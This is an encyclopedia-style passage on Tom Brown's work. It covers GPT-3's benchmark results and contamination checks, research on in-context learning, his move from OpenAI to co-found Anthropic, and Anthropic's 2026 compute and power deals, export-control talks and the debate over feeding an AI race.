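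GPT-3 could do arithmetic when given examples in the prompt, but its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. It got every two-digit addition and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right, compared with 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. Accuracy on both operations fell to about 25% with four digits and 10% with five. GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of its mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, such as failing to carry a 1.

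The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and other arithmetic problems less than 10% of the time. The smooth fall in loss did not predict this jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) oversimplifies when it generalises from such cases and puts the emergence of few-shot learning at around 100 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter model with few-shot prompts beat the previous record-holder, which had 17 billion.

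For the news test, the team took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com and had each model write articles of about 200 words for them. About 80 Americans per model then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest GPT-3 model and 52% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for the largest model was also 52% when the articles were about 500 words long. The test did not check whether the articles were true, and GPT-3 could not look up the events in the headlines.

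GPT-3 was much weaker at comparing two pieces of text. In ANLI, a model reads two sentences and must judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40% in the test's three rounds, where guessing would score about 33%. On the high-school questions in RACE, a set of English exams, it scored 46.8%, against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system. On QuAC, which uses dialogues between a student and a teacher, it scored 44.3 against 74.4. Brown and his colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads only from left to right and so cannot reread the first sentence in light of the second, as some other models can. Brown was less sure, and said of the ANLI-type results, "I don't know why that is".

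### Test questions in the training text

Training text taken from the web may include the questions later used to test the model. The team tried to prevent this data contamination by searching the training text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test, then removing the run and some text around it. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team found the bug after training the model, and training it again would have cost too much.

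They instead estimated how much the overlap had affected GPT-3's scores. For each test, they set aside every question that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 long, with the training text, and scored GPT-3 on the rest. A lower score on these clean questions would suggest that memorisation had inflated the original result. In a quarter of the tests, the search flagged more than half the questions, but most scores changed little. On LAMBADA, which had substantial real overlap, the score fell from 86.4% to 86.0%.

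The team marked two results with an asterisk:

- On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 82.3% to 79.3% without the flagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorise, showed a similar fall, so the flagged questions may simply have been easier.
- On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the score fell from 88.6% to 86.2%. The training text contained 132 of the 273 questions, though in a different format.

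The team left out the Children's Book Test and four tests based on Wikipedia because GPT-3 had trained on almost all of their text. But a high overlap was not always a problem. The search flagged over 90% of QuAC, but every overlap the team inspected was in the background passage, not in the questions or answers.

This was careful work for 2020, and it makes it unlikely that memorisation greatly inflated the scores on most of the tests. It is weaker evidence against small effects. The clean questions may be easier or harder than the others, which could hide some memorisation, and a search for identical words misses questions that were paraphrased on a web page.

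### Learning a task or recognising it

The paper's title calls language models "learners", but Brown and colleagues did not know whether examples in a prompt teach GPT-3 a new task or only help it recognize one it learned in training. If they only help it recognize tasks, few-shot prompting will fail on any task it did not learn in training.

The best evidence that GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt came from invented puzzles of a kind rare on the web. In one, it had to recover a word that had random symbols inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Examples can also help by clarifying the instructions for a task the model can already do. GPT-3 could already finish sentences, but its score on LAMBADA rose from 76% with no examples to 86% with a few, probably because they showed that the answer had to be exactly one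 word.

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by replacing some of the words in the examples and questions with unrelated words. In one version, each word always had the same replacement, so "school" always became "apple", and a model could in principle work out the code. In the other, the replacement was random each time. With 20 examples, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with 72.3% accuracy under the consistent code and 64.7% under random replacement. With 50 examples, the gap grew to ten points. Recognising a familiar task cannot easily explain this gap, since both versions replace the same words. However, the gap was only about two points on the two other kinds of task, and a model with 70 billion parameters did not show a larger gap.

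Both processes seem to occur, in different parts of the model. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, the Transformer components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads push the model towards the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and others push it towards the correct answer within that set. The researchers could interfere with one process largely independently of the other.

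Models also fail to learn a fully general rule from a prompt. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave models patterns of random tokens, which the models could not have memorised. The models continued the patterns but did worse when the tokens were rare, while a true copying rule would work equally well for any token. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) accepts that few-shot prompting meets a mathematical definition of learning, but found that it generalises poorly to unseen tasks and that its accuracy varies widely between formally similar tasks.

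On this evidence, calling the models "learners" is defensible but generous. They do pick up some new rules from a prompt, but much of a typical few-shot score probably comes from recognising the task. The experiments on codes, attention heads and random patterns all used models smaller than GPT-3, so the balance between learning and recognition may have been different in GPT-3.

### Warnings in 2020

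The GPT-3 paper also includes an early study of bias by Sandhini Agarwal. After a phrase such as "The detective was a", GPT-3 gave male words a higher probability than female ones for 83% of 388 occupations. On average, female words were about a third as likely as male ones. Adding "competent", as in "The competent detective was a", lowered this to about an eighth, while adding "incompetent" made almost no difference. GPT-3 also produced words such as "violent" and "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions.

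Ariel Herbert-Voss analysed the threat from people who might use language models for disinformation or fraud, for the section on misuse. The team had been following forums where such people talk, and had seen no successful use since the burst of interest that followed GPT-2's release in 2019. They thought the danger from less skilled groups was not immediate, because a bot that writes nonsense even 1% of the time still needs a person to check its output. They expected later models to be reliable enough to change this.

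In his August 2020 talk, Brown said that GPT-3 was expensive to train and run and had an outdated architecture, but he thought these problems were solvable. He was more worried that nobody could see how the model reached its answers, that it behaved strangely on unfamiliar input, and that it kept the biases of its training text. He did not expect GPT-4 to fix any of this. He asked more researchers to work on making models interpretable and robust, which he called "the most obvious public good" because everyone could use a solution at once.

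In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a press statement for the NeurIPS 2020 conference with the same title as the paper, OpenAI warned that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling" and that GPT-3 would need new ideas. Developers added new ideas, including training from human feedback, but the limits of scaling were not close. Models kept improving with more compute, and by 2025 Brown estimated that spending on it was growing about threefold a year.

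## Leaving OpenAI and supplying Anthropic with computing power

Brown left OpenAI in late 2020 with a group that had worked on GPT-3 and AI safety. They founded Anthropic, where his job became getting enough computing power and making it usable.

### Two accounts of the departure

At OpenAI, a safety group and a scaling group both reported to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. In the interview that InfoCaptor transcribed, Brown said their members worked together extremely well, partly because they discussed everything in open Slack channels. They also took the scaling laws more seriously than anyone else at the company. They expected humanity to hand control to AI systems at some point, which could go very badly if the systems' aims did not match people's. They wanted an institution that could "handle the weight of that".

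Brown gave a similar account in September 2026, on stage with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The researchers had become confident from the scaling laws that human-level AI might be less than ten years away rather than 50, and that confidence led to the founding of Anthropic, IANS reported. But Brown said in the earlier interview that it "wasn't clear at all" to him at the time that leaving was right for the world. He now thinks it was a good choice, though he is judging it as a founder of a company that has since succeeded.

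OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom the company did not name, were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Both sides were friendly, and Amodei told staff that everyone still shared the goal of safe AI. In the same announcement, OpenAI put research, product and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati, who wanted to build models into products and learn from doing so how to deploy them safely.

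The two plans differed most clearly on products. OpenAI had started selling access to GPT-3 that year and meant to learn from its customers, while the people leaving apparently wanted to do research first. Neither account mentions a dispute over GPT-3, the direction of research or the leadership. This is only weak evidence that there was no dispute, since OpenAI was writing a farewell and Brown was explaining his own company's origins almost five years later. Amodei had been setting OpenAI's research direction jointly with Ilya Sutskever, so his departure changed the leadership whatever its cause.

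### Too little capacity for the first Claude

Anthropic began during the pandemic with seven co-founders, while OpenAI had a billion dollars and far more famous researchers. Brown recalls that about 25 people from OpenAI joined within a few months, so the new company had a team that already knew how to work together. In the first year he worked mainly on building the software to train a model and getting the chips to train it on. He also did routine start-up chores, such as opening a company credit-card account.

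By the summer of 2022, people at Y Combinator were using an early version of Anthropic's Claude as a chatbot in Slack. Anthropic did not release it as a product. Brown said the company was unsure whether a release would be good for the world and had not thought hard enough about how it hoped to do good. OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn, and Anthropic opened access to its own models afterwards.

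Because Anthropic was undecided about releasing Claude, it put off building the systems to run it for the public and could not have served many users in 2022. Brown called this delay a lesson for himself.

Serving a popular model can take more computing than training it. Producing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so a model like GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, would use as much arithmetic to produce 900 billion tokens as it did in training. Ten million people who each got three 1,000-token answers a day would reach that total in 30 days, and the chips would have to be available whenever they asked.

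### Several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on three main families of accelerators, which are chips built for neural networks: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The chips differ in their memory and in how they exchange data, so code that keeps one kind busy can leave another idle much of the time. Brown said that Anthropic has to split its performance engineers among the platforms, which he called "a ton of extra work". The split also makes good software harder to write, and Brown had valued OpenAI's move from TPUs to GPUs for the reliable software it brought.

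In return, Anthropic can buy from a larger supply of chips. It can also match chips to jobs, because some chips are better for training and others for inference (running a finished model for users).

By October 2026, Anthropic had added GPUs from AMD, a rival of Nvidia, to its mix of chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, describes software that assigns jobs to different chips across several cloud companies. The software took years to build. Anthropic told investors that this approach lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

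That independence matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own needs first when chips are scarce, and might learn about its plans from its orders.

### The agreements of 2026

On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the industry measures computing in electric power because power limits how many chips a site can run. Later that month, Anthropic announced a larger agreement with Amazon, which gave the same figures on its own site. The listing filing then revealed a plan called Anthropic Direct and deals with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

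| Supplier | Chips | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | TPUs | About 3.5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Amazon | Mainly Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 gigawatts, over $100 billion | Ten years from April 2026 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 |
| Partners in Anthropic Direct | Not specified | $125.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases |

Broadcom disclosed the figure of 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing, according to Tom's Hardware. That capacity is in addition to 1 gigawatt of TPUs due in 2026, and Anthropic's use of it depends on the company's continued commercial success.

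The Amazon agreement was to supply nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon, which had earlier invested $8 billion in Anthropic, invested another $5 billion and may add up to $20 billion more. Some of the money Anthropic pays Amazon will therefore have come from Amazon.

Together, the Google and Amazon agreements should give Anthropic about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and up to 9.5 gigawatts once both are complete.

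Anthropic Direct is meant to reduce the company's dependence on its competitors. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing power from them.

Brown's team has grown to manage all this. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic*, that Blomfield, who co-founded the British digital bank Monzo, was taking leave from Y Combinator to work on computing alongside Brown. He had no background in data centres, but much of the work is now negotiating with suppliers.

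### Brown's forecasts and what happened

In August 2025, Brown estimated that spending on AI computing was growing threefold a year. At that rate, he said, the build-out would be bigger in 2026 than either the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project. He considered growth in 2026 already locked in, but 2027 still somewhat open. He expected power to be the biggest bottleneck, especially in the United States, and noted that people were already using jet engines to generate it. Asked whether the answer was renewables or nuclear, he said he wanted all of them and wished nuclear plants were easier to build.

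Anthropic's accounts show very rapid expansion, though one company's accounts cannot confirm a growth rate for a whole industry. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895.4 billion by early November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over 20 years, the longest period involved, that would be about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion a year at that pace. Much of the committed money falls due sooner, because the SpaceX deals and the Anthropic Direct leases are far shorter than 20 years.

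Demand grew even faster. In April, Anthropic said its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and admitted that growth in consumer use had made Claude less reliable at busy times. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company scrambled for capacity after unexpected demand for its programming tool, Claude Code, and another Claude product, Cowork.

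Anthropic ran short of computing power and spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter, nearly as much as all its computing had cost in the second. It told investors that this capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It blamed this spending and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its change from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

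Brown's 2025 remarks help explain why this is hard to avoid. He said the success of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code had each surprised him, and that Anthropic releases models quickly, often without knowing how well they will do. But chips and power must be ordered years in advance. If the order is too small, the company has to rent more at short notice or let its service suffer. If it is too large, the company must still pay for it, even though customers are free to leave. Kahn (2026) singled out this risk in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

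His forecast about power has held up well. Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that access to power can limit data-centre expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). Days later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had taken over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators from OnePWR, a Texas company, for $3.4 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, called the deal the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company.

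The generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, excluding fuel. The Amazon agreement works out at $20 billion or more per gigawatt over ten years, so generating equipment is a small part of the total cost. A shortage of power can still delay everything, because the chips can't run without it. Taking over another company's existing orders presumably gets the generators sooner than placing new ones.

Anthropic has also signed some power deals that run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

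### The talks over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and access to both stopped. A phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, set off the crackdown, according to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Yet Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider and had committed $13 billion to the company.

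Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was by then facing accusations of recklessness, while more than 100 cybersecurity experts wanted the decision reversed. The talks went poorly at first. *Anthropic’s White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track* (Pearl, 2026) cited a Wired report that the White House had begun dealing with Brown instead of Dario Amodei. Wired's anonymous sources described Amodei as a poor listener, and one of them said Brown "can actually engage". *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department soon lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

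In *Lutnick*, a report for Axios, Curi (2026) called Brown "instrumental" in repairing relations and said he had spoken several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It is less clear how much Brown's manner mattered. When Curi's colleague Mike Allen asked Lutnick in September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick answered that he trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked". This suggests that the company's concessions mattered at least as much as the change of negotiator.

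The role also suits Brown's main job, because he had wanted the government to permit more data centres since at least 2025. At a G20 meeting in September, he praised a post by President Trump supporting data centres. He said that they bring jobs and tax revenue, and that companies now design them to add power to the grid. The gas generators that Anthropic bought two months later seem to be for its own data centres. They would reduce what it draws from the grid rather than add to the public supply.

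### The charge of feeding the race

Brown and his co-founders left OpenAI believing that handing control to advanced AI could go very badly. Anthropic now buys computing power at a pace that may bring such systems sooner and push its rivals to keep up. An obvious objection is that a company founded for safety is adding to a race towards the danger its founders wanted to avoid.

Anthropic's statements to investors support part of the charge. Rijo reported that in the November version of its filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the October version as making self-improvement the core of the business plan and as showing that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improvement.

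The same filing contains a partial reply. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The argument is that if a careful laboratory stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. It has some support from 2022, when Anthropic held Claude back and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. But this is a poor test, because Anthropic also lacked the capacity for a large release.

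Anthropic's contracts help to create new computing supply, which weakens the reply. If the supply were fixed, every chip Anthropic bought would be one fewer for a rival. Global Data Center Hub pointed out that Anthropic's promise to pay lets other companies finance the buildings and equipment. Brown's campaign for more American data centres would also increase the computing power available to everyone, including laboratories that he and his co-founders consider less careful.

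Brown will have a say in how Anthropic handles this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law also requires it to balance its shareholders' interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

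The $895 billion of commitments Anthropic chose to sign makes a pause more expensive, because most of the payments would presumably continue. Anthropic could still use the chips to run its existing models, which brought in about two dollars for every dollar spent on computing in the second quarter. But if it paused alone, customers could move to a rival's newer model while Anthropic still owed the payments. They would have less reason to leave if the whole industry paused, so the contracts give Anthropic a stronger financial reason to insist that everyone stop together.
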